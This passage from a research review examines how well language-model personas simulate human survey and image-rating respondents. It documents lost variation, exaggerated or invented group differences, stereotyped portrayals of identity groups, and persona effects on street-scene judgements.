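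Ku and colleagues tested a related idea, that the mechanism that makes models refuse sensitive requests also suppresses variation in their answers. Disabling it raised the ratio of simulated to human SD from .85 to .90 for gpt-oss, but lowered it from .84 to .76 for Qwen3.5 and from .67 to .45 for Gemma3. Refusal is only one product of a model's training, so these results don't rule out a broader effect of preference training. Suchecki and Florès consider such an effect plausible but say that nobody has established it as the cause of the lost variation in the models they tested.

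#### Thin profiles

A persona with only a few facts leaves a model little reason to distinguish between people. The overall spread of answers does tend to be larger in studies with more detailed personas:

| Study | Facts in the persona | Simulated SD ÷ human SD |
|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues | 14 demographic facts | .23–.24 |
| Shi and Haupt | Specialisms, interests and training | about .65–.83 |
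| Ku and colleagues | 5 demographic facts and 28 answers | .67–.85 |
| Suchecki and Florès | 10 facts about circumstances and 21 values | about .78–.93 |

The studies also differ in their models and questions, so the table is only suggestive. Lam and colleagues' figure is low partly because they asked about theft, bribery and terrorism, which a model can easily condemn in every case.

Kumagae and Kaneko made a cleaner comparison. In their main test, each prompt contained up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers. Including all of the earlier answers improved the scores for all six models on both surveys, but every model still did worse than a statistical method that reproduced how pairs of answers go together in the human data.

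A profile with few details wouldn't by itself cause the loss of variation. A model given only the description "a 40-year-old woman from Warsaw" could still produce a wide range of answers over 100 runs, as 100 such women would. The variation is lost only if the model repeats one answer for the profile. In that case, adding facts makes the answers differ more between profiles but doesn't restore the disagreement among people who share one. This fits what Suchecki and Florès found with 31 attributes.

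The models' answers also depended on those attributes differently from real people's answers. Personal values accounted for about a third of the predictable variation in people's answers, but for more than half in Gemini's and about seven-tenths in GPT-5-mini's. The most influential attribute tended to be the one closest in meaning to the question. Someone's stated concern for nature, for example, is an obvious clue to how worried they are about climate change, but many people who care about nature don't worry much about the climate. A model could likewise give too much weight to cyclist type when the question is about a busy road. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential attributes for each question, about half of the variation that the persona had explained disappeared, and GPT-5-mini relied on a few of the remaining attributes instead. The personal values always came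 last in the persona, just before the question, which may have given them extra weight.

#### Missing personal history

Two people with identical profiles may disagree about immigration because one has an immigrant neighbour and the other has just read about a crime. Survey researchers have long argued that people answer from whatever considerations come to mind, so even the same person's answers vary. A list of attributes doesn't include these experiences or considerations. Sampling the model's answers more randomly could imitate the resulting spread, but it couldn't match each answer to the person who gave it.

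This explanation is hard to test because researchers would have to collect each person's history and give it to the model. Agents built from long interviews are one attempt to do this. The studies that vary temperature or add survey answers can't show whether the explanation is correct, because a person's answers reflect their history only indirectly.

### Describing a group instead of answering as its members

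Suchecki and Florès compare the model to a judge who uses a few clues to work out what a certain kind of person would say. If that is right, it may be better to ask the model to estimate a group's answers than to answer as a member of the group. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They obtained a group's distribution of opinions from models by reading the probability of each answer, by having the model write out a series of simulated answers, and by asking it to state the percentages. Models gave a more accurate distribution when they stated the percentages than when they simulated answers.

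## Stereotyped and misattributed answers in text simulations

When simulated respondents of one type vary too little, the gap between two types looks large relative to the spread, even if the model has the gap right in rating points. But models often get the points wrong too. Suppose women rate a busy road half a point less safe than men do, and both rate a park path the same. A simulator could make three different mistakes:

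- *Exaggeration*: its female personas rate the road two points lower than its male ones.
- *Invention*: its female personas also rate the path lower.
- *An outsider's voice*: its female personas answer as men imagine women would, perhaps by worrying about strangers where real women mostly mention lorries.

Researchers can detect exaggeration and invention by surveying both groups. To detect answers that sound like an outsider's, they also have to ask outsiders to imitate the group.

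### Exaggerated and invented differences

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, had models answer as 9,249 real participants in a 2012 American survey about the arts and say which of 17 kinds of music they liked. Each persona gave the participant's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education and income, and whether they lived in a city. GPT-4.1 answered 30 times per person, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answered 15 times each, for a total of 554,940 simulated respondents.

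The researchers then used regressions to estimate how much each characteristic changed the chance of liking a genre, holding the others constant. Some of the differences, in percentage points:

| Genre and comparison | Real gap | Simulated gap | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, white minus other respondents | +20.2 | +43.1 | Exaggerated |
| Broadway musicals, women minus men | +10.7 | +56.0 | Exaggerated |
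| Reggae, white minus other respondents | −3.9 | −40.4 | Exaggerated |
| Electronic, white minus other respondents | +1.6 (not significant) | −13.6 | Invented |
| Folk, women minus men | +0.3 (not significant) | +8.5 | Invented |
| Country, women minus men | +5.4 | +0.8 | Mostly lost |
| Pop, white minus other respondents | +7.5 | −16.5 | Reversed |

The models also linked a taste for classical music and jazz to income, although income was not significantly related to either in the human data. Ma and colleagues compare this pattern to the cultural hierarchy of mid-20th-century America, so the models may have reproduced a stereotype that used to be more accurate.

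The models got some differences between groups right, reproducing the link between age and liking country or bluegrass almost exactly. They understated how much more older people like classic rock, but that may be because at least 95% of simulated respondents liked it, compared with 51% of real ones, which left little room for a difference by age. Simulated respondents also liked too many genres overall (40 to 46%, against 24% for real respondents), which is a serious error but not a stereotype about any group.

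Ma and colleagues suggest that the internet contains a lot of writing about who likes what (opera is for the elite, hip-hop is for the young) and very little that resembles a representative survey. They couldn't test this explanation in their study.

Models also exaggerate group differences outside music. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four models on two large surveys of attitudes and values and reports that they inflated gaps between groups two- to fourfold. A team using their answers to choose which group to target would have picked the wrong one in half of the American cases. The inflation must have been uneven, because multiplying every gap by the same amount would have kept the groups in the right order.

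*Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, reports a related result for images. Models described street scenes from the perspective of seven world regions. In 19 of 21 combinations of model and region, the persona from that region described its streets more warmly than the other personas did. Descriptions written by people in England, Scotland and Wales tended to show the opposite pattern.

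### Party as a shortcut

A stereotype can make individual predictions more accurate while it distorts the groups. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an unfinished draft, compared models with 17,673 Americans on 30 policy questions. (The abstract counts 18 models, but the tables list about 30.) The best of them, Claude 3 Haiku, matched 72% of individual answers. Choosing the majority answer every time would have matched about 57%. Shor and colleagues express the improvement as a proportionate reduction in error:

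(baseline errors − model errors) / baseline errors = (.427 − .279) / .427 = .35

Much of this improvement seems to come from party affiliation. Shor and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on a person's party and used other characteristics much less accurately. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, and the parties are equally large. A model that gives everyone their party's majority answer is right 70% of the time, while a model that ignores party is right only half the time. But always choosing the most likely answer also widens the gap between the parties from 40 points to 100.

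The real results show the same pattern in milder form. Shor and colleagues placed real and simulated people on a single left–right scale based on all their answers. The simulated distance between the parties was typically 2.2 to 3.6 times the real distance, depending on the class of model, though in one small model it was a quarter smaller than the real distance.

These errors can cancel out across the whole sample. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates of support for a policy were off by an average of 10 points for the whole sample, but by 18 points for Democrats and 30 for Republicans. Every model had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. A researcher who checked only the national figures would have overestimated the accuracy of the figures for each party.

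Shor and colleagues also conclude that the models do worse on rare groups such as Black Republicans, but in their results GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 for white Republicans. The real percentages are also uncertain by several points, because there were only 121 Black Republicans. In other studies, Taday Morocho and colleagues found that personas caused disproportionate distortions in under-represented groups, whereas Ma and colleagues found that the models were slightly worse at simulating white, richer and better-educated people.

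Even the order of the facts in a persona affects the model's answers. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 people in 100 random orders. Estimated support for limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. Most questions varied less, with a standard deviation of about two points, but a small simulated gap could still depend on the order the researcher chose.

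#### Opinions that fit together too neatly

If party determined every answer, a simulated person's view on guns would predict their view on trade. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared such connections in 28 models and a 2024 American survey, using 52 questions about attitudes. They measured, among other things, the share of variance explained by the first principal component, the single combination of questions that captures the most variation. This share would be about 2% (1/52) if the questions were unrelated, and 100% if a single left–right position determined every answer. They concluded that the models distort the structure of people's beliefs. This agrees with Suchecki and Florès, whose simulated Europeans had about half as many independent patterns of opinion as real ones.

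Simulated answers can match the average strength of the associations between real answers while getting the individual associations wrong. In Ma and colleagues' music data, the average association between two genres, on a scale from 0 to 1, was .25 for simulated people and .26 for real ones. But across all 136 pairs of genres, the simulated and real values correlated at only .06. For example, the association between hip-hop and bluegrass was .07 for real people and .61 for simulated ones. The measure doesn't show the direction of an association, but probably few simulated people liked both genres, because the models made white personas far more likely to enjoy bluegrass and far less likely to enjoy hip-hop.

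### Answering as outsiders imagine

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) is the main study of whether personas answer like members of a group or like outsiders imagining them. It covers 16 American identities: three races, three genders, four combinations of race and gender, three generations, and three categories of disability (impaired vision, ADD or ADHD, and none). For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would, for a total of 3,200 people. Four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open ones) gave 100 answers each to prompts such as "Speak from the perspective of a woman living in America."

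Everyone answered in their own words. One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group. Others asked about political issues on which the groups tend to differ, and some were annotation tasks, such as explaining whether a message is toxic.

Wang and colleagues compared the answers by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. For each of the model's answers, they measured the distance to the nearest answer by a group member and to the nearest by an outsider. If the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders', they counted the group as misportrayed. Five other measures used average distances, shared words, or scores from 1 to 5 that summarised each answer.

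On the question about life in America, there were 24 comparisons for each identity (six measures for each of four models). Personas described as white were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of them, those with impaired vision in 18, and non-binary ones in 16. On politics, there were 48 comparisons for each identity, and white personas were significantly closer to the outsiders in 15, those with impaired vision in 27, and non-binary ones in 32. Women and members of Generation Z were also closer to the outsiders in more than half of the political comparisons. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, responding as someone with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

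These counts make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the six measures all use the same answers. Members and outsiders often didn't differ significantly, so a model could be closer to the outsiders by only a small margin. On the annotation tasks, which are the most like rating an image, Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal.

They think misportrayal happens because online text rarely identifies its author. When a phrase such as "a blind person" does appear, the writer may well be sighted. White people seldom mention their own race, so much of the text about being white may come from others.

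*A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 personas written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with responses written by people. These newer models also overemphasised race and overused culturally coded language. This may reflect an outsider's view of the group, or simply exaggeration.

To measure flattening within groups, Wang and colleagues counted the unusual word sequences in the answers, measured the distance between the answers' embeddings in two ways, and counted how many of the five summary scores appeared. On nearly all of these measures, every model's answers varied less than those of real group members. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five scores in 100 answers. The models' non-binary personas often complained that people ignored their pronouns, while one real participant explained that they use both "he" and "they".

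#### Possible remedies

Wang and colleagues tested three ways to reduce these problems:

- *Names instead of labels.* Calling the persona "Darnell Pierre" rather than "a Black man" usually brought Black personas closer to what members had written, though not all the way. It did less for white personas. Names also can't convey most disabilities.
- *A higher temperature.* This made GPT-4's answers more varied, but at 1.4 it was writing nonsense, and even then it reached human variety only in its word sequences.
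- *Personas without demographics.* Descriptions of someone's pets, favourite food and so on produced the widest range of answers in three of the four models. This may help a designer who wants ideas, but it can't tell them what any demographic group thinks. Some of the extra range also came from models repeating details of the persona.

Wang and colleagues also object on ethical grounds to replacing people, and better prompts would not remove this objection. Outsiders have often spoken for disabled people, for example by blindfolding sighted volunteers instead of recruiting blind ones. Wang and colleagues are more accepting of simulations that supplement human participants, as in a pilot study, or that spare people from distressing material.

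### Measuring caricature without human answers

An earlier method avoids the cost of recruiting people. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, define a caricature as an answer that exaggerates what is distinctive about the persona instead of responding to the topic. They measure it in three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 100 comments on a topic as an unspecified "person", and 100 comments as the persona with no topic given. These are the two reference sets.
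2. GPT-4 writes 100 comments on the topic as the persona, and a classifier tries to distinguish them from the unspecified person's. If it does no better than chance, the persona made no detectable difference, so there is no caricature.
3. The researchers find the words that best distinguish the two reference sets, and use the embeddings of those words to define a direction from "topic" to "persona". They then measure how far the persona's comments on the topic lie in that direction.

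The final score is:

exaggeration = (a − b) / (c − b)

The score is (a − b)/(c − b), where a is the average similarity to the "persona" direction for the persona's comments on the topic, b is the same for the unspecified person's comments on the topic, and c is the same for the persona's comments without a topic. If a, b and c are .30, .10 and .50, the score is .20/.40, or .5. A score of 0 means the persona writes about the topic like the unspecified person, and 1 means it writes as if it had no topic.

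Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas this way. In simulated forum posts, the scores were highest for the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. Scores were also higher for general topics, such as health, than for specific ones. When the topic was computers, GPT-4's non-binary persona wrote about identity and activism.

The calculation uses no human answers, so it can't show whether real members of a group would write the same way. A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes either. For example, the "woman" persona scored low, but when given no topic, GPT-4 had her praise her new vacuum cleaner.

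The method also needs free text, so it can't be applied to a rating alone. This kind of caricature should be less likely when the task is as specific as rating one particular photograph, although Ma and colleagues' simulated respondents exaggerated differences between groups even when they only answered yes or no.

### The opinions a model starts from

A simulated answer can also reflect the model's default opinions instead of the persona's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine early models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 opinion-poll questions. For each question they calculated:

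alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers, and N is the number of answer options. Suppose there are four options and everyone in a group chooses "a great deal". A model that always chooses the next option, "a fair amount", scores 1 − 1/3, or .67, while one that always chooses "not at all" scores 0.

Without a persona, the models' answers agreed with the American public's about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people than models without that training did. One model trained on human feedback gave answers that amounted to over 99% approval of Joe Biden.

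Santurkar and colleagues then told the models which group to represent, using the answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to belong to the group. Most models' answers moved only modestly closer to the group's. People over 65, widowed people and Mormons were among those the models represented poorly, and the prompts didn't solve the problem.

All but one of the newer models in Shor and colleagues' study simulated Republicans who were further to the right than real Republicans. If the models had kept liberal default opinions, their simulated Republicans would have been too moderate instead.

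### Telling a real tendency from a stereotype

A simulator should still account for differences between groups. White Americans are about 20 points more likely to enjoy country music than other Americans with the same age, income and other recorded characteristics, so a simulator that showed no gap would be wrong. Cheng and colleagues likewise accept that a persona may properly change an answer, and count a difference as caricature only if it is also exaggerated.

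An exaggerated gap between groups is still more accurate than no gap if it is less than twice the real size. If the real gap is g and the simulated gap is k times as large, the simulated gap is wrong by |k − 1| × g, while assuming no gap is wrong by g. For country music, k is about 2.1, so the simulated gap is off by 23 points, slightly worse than ignoring race. For Broadway musicals, k is above 5, so ignoring gender would have been much more accurate. A gap inflated two- to fourfold is at best as accurate as assuming no gap, though it may still show which group gives higher ratings.

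To tell whether a simulated gap is a stereotype, researchers need enough real answers to the same question from both groups. Ma and colleagues' human sample was large enough to show that the models' 14-point racial gap for electronic music was wrong. A survey of 100 people might also have found no significant gap, but it would have been too small to rule out a 14-point one.

The most useful questions for telling an accurate model from a stereotyped one are those where the real difference goes against the stereotype, because the two models may answer other questions similarly. One such difference is that women like country music more than men do. For cyclists, both models would predict that the strong and fearless are more comfortable on a busy road, but only the accurate one would also predict Cabral and Kim's finding in Edmonton that more of these riders than of the two middle groups are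 uncomfortable on separated paths.

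## Experiments that change only the persona shown with an image

The simplest way to test a persona's effect on visual judgements is to show a model the same image and ask the same question several times, changing only the persona. If the answers differ by more than they do when one prompt is repeated, the persona text must have caused the difference. This isolates the effect of an attribute such as age better than a survey of people can, since older respondents may also be poorer or live in quieter places than younger ones. But it only shows how the attribute affects the model, not whether people differ in the same way.

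Suppose a model rates a street's safety as 4 out of 5 for a confident cyclist, 2 for a concerned one, and 3 without a persona. What these ratings show depends on what researchers compare them with:

| Comparison | Invented result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The two personas with each other | 4 and 2 | The persona changes the rating by two points |
| Each persona with the persona-free answer | 4 and 2, against 3 | The two personas move the rating in opposite directions |
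| The persona-free answer with the average for all cyclists | 3 and 3 | The model is right about the street in general |
| Each persona with matching cyclists | 4 and 2, against 3.2 and 2.8 | The gap has the right direction but is five times too large |

Only the last comparison tests whether the personas are accurate, and few of the experiments include it.

### How far personas move ratings

Personas can change a model's answers a great deal. In *Urban Safety Perception Through the Lens of Large Multimodal Models*, Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025) had LLaVA 1.6, a small model now several generations old, label street photographs from 56 cities as "safe" or "unsafe". Each persona had a gender, an age group or one of 32 nationalities.

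| Persona | Photographs labelled "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| None | 33.6% |
| Male | 36.9% |
| Female | 48.8% |
| Young | 38.4% |
| Middle-aged | 38.5% |
| Elderly | 65.8% |
| From Singapore (lowest nationality) | 19.7% |
| From Botswana (highest nationality) | 40.2% |

With the elderly persona, the model labelled nearly twice as many photographs unsafe as it did without a persona. The male and female personas both produced more "unsafe" labels than the persona-free prompt, so simply mentioning a gender seems to have had an effect. The prompt may have made these changes larger because it allowed only two answers and told the model not to assume safety without clear evidence. A slight change in the probabilities could therefore change the labels of many borderline photographs.

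The personas had much less effect on which cities ranked as safest. City rankings under the different prompts correlated at .976, so the personas mostly raised or lowered the number of "unsafe" labels across all cities. They may still have changed how streets ranked within a city, which would matter more to a planner.

Beneduce and colleagues did not compare the personas with matching groups of people, so the differences could be accurate, exaggerated or invented. They did have safety scores pooled from all raters' choices, but even the labels the model gave without a persona matched these poorly. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its "safe" labels that were right with the share of safe photographs it found, was 59%. The researchers counted a photograph as safe if its human score was above average. If that made about half of the photographs safe, a model that always answered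 "safe" would have scored about 67%.

Da Silva and colleagues found much smaller effects with Qwen3-VL, a newer model of about the same size, which judged the mood of 50 urban photographs under 24 personas. They scored its five labels from −2 (negative) to 2 (positive):

| Attribute | Average label |
|---|---|
| Income | High −0.04, low −0.32 |
| Personality | Empathetic −0.08, analytical −0.21, pragmatic −0.25 |
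| Politics | Progressive −0.13, conservative −0.23 |
| Gender | Female −0.18, male −0.18 |

Income had the largest effect. The gap of 0.28 is equivalent to the low-income personas choosing a label one step lower on 14 of the 50 photographs and the same label on the rest. Gender had no measurable effect. The difference between progressive and conservative personas was statistically significant, but the test treated almost 60,000 answers as independent when most were near-copies.

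The 24 personas together explained only 0.8% of the variation in the answers. This somewhat understates their influence, because the photographs ranged fairly evenly from negative to positive, so much of the variation came from differences between photographs. The personas would explain a larger share of the variation among answers to the same photograph.

Regional personas had modest effects on three larger models. In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3,000 street scenes from 0 to 100. They did this both without a persona and when asked for the view of "a person with a cultural background from" one of seven regions, such as sub-Saharan Africa. Adding a region changed the average wealth score by 0.14 to 0.22 standard deviations, depending on the model, the average safety score by 0.13 to 0.19, and the average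 beauty score by only 0.07 to 0.11. The sub-Saharan African persona had the largest overall effect in all three models. The prompt told the models to judge only from visible evidence and not to speculate about hidden social facts, which may have kept the effects small.

Larger models may also respond less to personas. Li and colleagues tested 19 models on photographs and measured how far each persona's mix of answers differed from the average for its attribute (gender, age or education). For example, if a model called 60% of photographs "positive" as a woman and 50% as a man, each figure would be five percentage points from the average of 55%. In one family, InternVL2.5, these differences shrank steadily as the models got larger. On a separate collection of paintings, the family's score fell from 0.47 for a model with 2 billion parameters to 0.20 for one with 38 billion.

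Li and colleagues interpret the lower scores as greater fairness, which makes sense if the model should give everyone the same assessment. But a model that ignored its persona completely would get a perfect score of 0. When the aim is to simulate different viewers, a low score may therefore just mean that the model understates the differences between groups.

These results also show how much a gap between groups can depend on the model. LLaVA gave the "unsafe" label 12 percentage points more often with the female persona than with the male one, while gender made no difference to Qwen3-VL's mood ratings. The tasks were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a gap found in one model is weak evidence of how women and men differ.

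### Explanations change more than captions

A persona may change a model's explanation even when it barely changes the rating. *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, had Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 judge the same 50 photographs under the same 24 personas. Each answer included a caption, a few tags from a fixed list (such as "abandoned"), and a one-sentence justification of the mood rating.

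The researchers used embeddings to measure how similar two texts about the same photograph were. Captions were very similar regardless of persona, averaging .87 to .91 on a scale where 1 means identical. If personas respond to income, texts from two personas with the same income should be more alike than texts from two with different incomes. The table shows how much more alike they were, with gender for comparison:

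| | Qwen3-VL | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, same income | +.014 | +.021 |
| Justifications, same income | +.062 | +.101 |
| Captions, same gender | +.002 | +.002 |
| Justifications, same gender | +.002 | +.007 |

Income made the largest difference to the justifications in both models, and gender the smallest. This fits the earlier results for Qwen3-VL's ratings.

In a further test without random sampling, the researchers took one persona, a conservative and analytical woman, and changed only her income from low to high. Qwen3-VL's caption stayed exactly the same for 24 of the 50 photographs, while its justification changed for all 50. The average similarity between its two versions was .96 for captions and .61 for justifications, compared with .82 and .55 for Gemma 4.

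The contrast partly reflects the prompt's instruction to keep the persona out of the caption. Justifications might differ only because the model mentions the persona's circumstances, for example by starting with "On my income". The researchers suggest removing such phrases and measuring the similarity again. A different rating will also change the text, since explaining why a street looks "negative" requires different words from explaining why it looks "positive".

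Even a real change of emphasis wouldn't show that rich and poor viewers notice different things. *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* cites research that found richer and poorer communities perceive cities differently, but acknowledges that this does not validate the simulated differences. A designer who reads 20 simulated comments may feel they have heard from 20 different viewers, even if the ratings are nearly the same.

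### What a model answers without a persona

A model's answers aren't necessarily neutral when the prompt leaves out the persona. Beneduce and colleagues describe LLaVA's default view as that of a middle-aged man. Without a persona, LLaVA gave the same label as it did with the male persona on 90.0% of photographs and with the middle-aged persona on 89.8%, compared with 83.0% for the female persona and 67.8% for the elderly one. But the young persona was almost as close, at 89.3%.

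In Li and colleagues' study, 19 models judged the overall appeal of photographs without a persona. Seventeen gave answers closest to those of female raters, 17 to those of raters aged 22 to 25, and 17 to those of raters with a university education. The two studies could both be right, because Beneduce and colleagues compared the default answers with the model's own idea of a man, while Li and colleagues compared them with real men's and women's answers.

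Li and colleagues' counts show which group was closest, but not by how much. They may also be biased towards groups with many raters, because those groups' averages are steadier and so tend to look closer to any reasonable set of answers.

*Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* found that the short scene descriptions three models wrote without a persona were closest in meaning to those they wrote with the European and North American persona. Adding that region to the prompt changed the descriptions by an average distance of .134, compared with .174 for the other six regions, where 0 means no change in meaning. The pattern held for all three models.

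The researchers conclude that the models' apparently neutral view is culturally specific, but the result for Oceania complicates this. The descriptions for Oceania were among the furthest from the default, at .180, although most people there live in Australia and New Zealand, which have much in common culturally with Britain and North America. The models may associate the word "Oceania" mainly with Pacific islands. In a separate check using narrower regions, a persona from Australia and New Zealand was among those that changed the models' scores least. The distance from the default therefore seems to depend partly on what the models associate with the label, not just on the culture of the people it covers.

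#### Personas made the mood ratings more extreme

Da Silva and colleagues tested whether personas bring a model's ratings closer to people's. The two ends of the scale, "negative" and "positive", made up 77.8% of Qwen3-VL's answers with personas and 65 to 66% without, compared with 35.3% of people's answers.

The answers from the persona-free prompt were therefore closer to people's, but still far off. They were "neutral" about as often as people's were (23 to 25%, against 21%), but only about a tenth were "slightly negative" or "slightly positive", compared with about 44% of people's answers.

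The persona-free answers also agreed better with the most common human label for each photograph. The table shows macro F1, with the model reasoning before it answered in both conditions:

| Task | With personas | Without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Negative or not | .807 | .862 |
| Positive or not | .797 | .836 |
| Three labels | .588 | .665 |
| Five labels | .309 | .433 |

The model did better without personas in all four rows, but the rows are not independent because each regroups the same answers to the same photographs. The five-label comparison used only 36 photographs, and the persona score had a margin of error of about .09, so a larger test might find a smaller advantage. Without personas or the reasoning step, the model scored .425 on five labels, so the reasoning made little difference.

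It is also unclear whether the answers became more extreme because of the four attributes or because of the instruction to stay in character. A prompt with the same instructions but no demographic details would help separate the two explanations.

The human labels pool answers from raters of every background, and the researchers likewise pooled the answers of all 24 personas. The comparison therefore shows that this set of personas predicted the typical human label no better than a plain prompt did, and probably worse. It does not show whether the low-income personas answered like people with low incomes.

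### Whether a local persona sounds more like local people

*Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* also compared the models' descriptions with ones people had written. The researchers took 1,000 photographs from Geograph, a project in which volunteers photograph and describe places across Britain and Ireland. They asked the models to describe the photographs with and without a UK persona.

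The UK persona brought the descriptions slightly closer to the human ones in all three models. The average distance fell by .005 to .016, or roughly 1 to 3%, to between .518 and .525. The models' descriptions also remained far more positive than the volunteers'. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the descriptions the models wrote without a persona averaged .82 to .98, compared with .39 for the human texts.

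The volunteers' writing was also more varied. About 69% of the two-word sequences in their descriptions were distinct, compared with 34 to 39% in the models'. Some of this difference comes from the task, because the models had to write 55 to 75 words about what was visible without identifying the location, while the volunteers were writing for a website about particular places.

The study also compared many human writers with one simulated writer. Each photograph had one human description, and the researchers limited how many descriptions could come from the same volunteer. The result therefore shows that a model writes more uniformly across 1,000 photographs than a crowd does. It can't be used to measure flattening within a group, because it doesn't show how much British viewers would differ about the same photograph.

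### Comparisons with matching groups

#### Street scenes by gender, age and country

The same study compared the models' choices between pairs of street photographs with those of real groups, using human scores from the SPECS survey. With 90 pairs each for gender, age and country, and three models, there were 810 results:

| Outcome | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened (same choice for every group) | 81.7% | 662 |
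| Aligned (right choice for every group) | 2.2% | 18 |
| Reversed (opposite choice for every group) | 2.2% | 18 |
| Mixed | 13.9% | 112 |

Being right about every group is a strict requirement, and noise in the survey makes it harder to meet, so these figures may make the models look worse than they are. Suppose each human choice in the data has an 80% chance of reflecting what the group really thinks. A perfect simulation of the groups would then be aligned in only 64% of cases with two groups (.8²) and 33% with five (.8⁵).

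A persona can also change the scores of both photographs without changing the model's choice. The regional personas typically changed a score by about a fifth of a standard deviation or less, which would rarely change which of two photographs scored higher unless their scores were already close.

It is also unclear how the models answered for women, men and different age groups, because the published prompt templates have a place for a region or nation but none for gender or age. The 81.7% figure therefore shows that the models rarely gave groups different preferences in this test, but not how well they would do with a prompt that described each group.

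#### Emotions in photographs

Li and colleagues compared models given personas with real raters of the same gender, age and education. In one task, the models chose the emotion that a photograph conveys from eight options, such as awe, sadness and fear. Without a persona, 17 of the 19 models gave answers closest to women's, but when the prompt stated a gender, 17 were closest to men's.

Li and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards male preferences. Their results for individual models suggest that much of the change came from female personas becoming less like real women:

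| Model | Change in similarity to men | Change in similarity to women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +.040 | −.075 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +.118 | −.117 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +.027 | −.378 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | +.029 | +.020 |

Among the 15 models with published figures, stating the persona's gender made the answers less similar to women's in 13 models and to men's in 6. Stereotyping could explain this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, chose "fear" more often for female, younger and less educated personas. If real women chose it less often than the model did for female personas, adding "female" to the prompt could make its answers less like theirs. Li and colleagues' scores don't separate the errors by emotion, so this remains a guess.

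The reversal also appeared only in ratings of emotion. When the persona stated a gender, most of the 19 models still gave ratings closest to women's for the photographs' technical quality (15 models) and overall appeal (14 models). A persona that works for one kind of rating therefore may not work for another, even with the same photographs and raters.

#### Robots on a street

In a study of robots in Seoul, Jang and colleagues asked two models and 25 people to choose the safer of two images of the same street. The images differed only in whether they contained a delivery robot, a humanoid robot or no robot. They matched each person with ten personas of the same gender and age group.

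| Choice | People | Qwen3.8 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot over no robot | 59% | 53% | 48% |
| Humanoid over no robot | 28% | 13% | 37% |
| Humanoid over delivery robot | 24% | 4% | 7% |

The models differed most from people in the last row, which would have looked like the most reliable result without the human answers. Both models almost always preferred the delivery robot, and they made the same choice 92 to 94% of the time when the researchers repeated a question. Agreement between models, or between repeated answers from one model, therefore can't replace a comparison with human answers.

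The models did correctly predict that people would choose robots more often at night. The share of people who chose the humanoid over an empty street rose from 19% by day to 37% at night. Qwen's rise was similar, while Gemma's was about three times as large, from 8% to 65%. The image changed as well as the persona, so this result is better evidence that the models responded to the scene than that they could imitate different viewers.

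The sample was too small to confirm the gap of eight percentage points between men and women in choosing the humanoid over an empty street. With six trials per person, the gap would be only about 1.1 times its standard error even if every trial were independent. For the gap to be twice its standard error, the survey would need about 250 trials per gender, or 42 women and 42 men. It would actually need more people, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, but such a survey is still feasible.

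Age had a much larger effect on the models. From the youngest to the oldest personas, the share choosing the delivery robot over an empty street fell from 54% to 26% in Qwen and from 51% to 28% in Gemma. The prompt encouraged such differences by instructing the models to use the persona's age, income and other details. All the human respondents were in their 20s, 30s or 50s, so the study can't show whether older people are so much warier of delivery robots.

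There is some reason to doubt that personas make these models reproduce the judgements of different kinds of respondents. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared 61,200 model responses with individual people's ratings of a public set of images, some of which show violence or injury, and reports that the models behaved in line with stereotypes about older adults. LLaVA, when given an elderly persona, rated two-thirds of all streets unsafe, which may be another example of this stereotyping.

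## Comparisons of each simulated viewer with a real one

In the Seoul robot study, each real participant had ten simulated counterparts, matched only on gender and age group. A stricter design gives each participant one counterpart. Researchers write a persona card from what the participant reported about themselves, show the model the same images, and compare the two sets of ratings.

Pairing each simulated viewer with a real one makes differences between their ratings easier to interpret. If mostly young women rated a photograph, its simulated raters are also mostly young women, so a difference between the two averages can't come from simulating the wrong mix of people. Researchers can also use the pairs to check each image's average rating, differences between groups and individual answers. But a simulated viewer matches its real counterpart only on what the survey recorded.

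### Reactions to short videos

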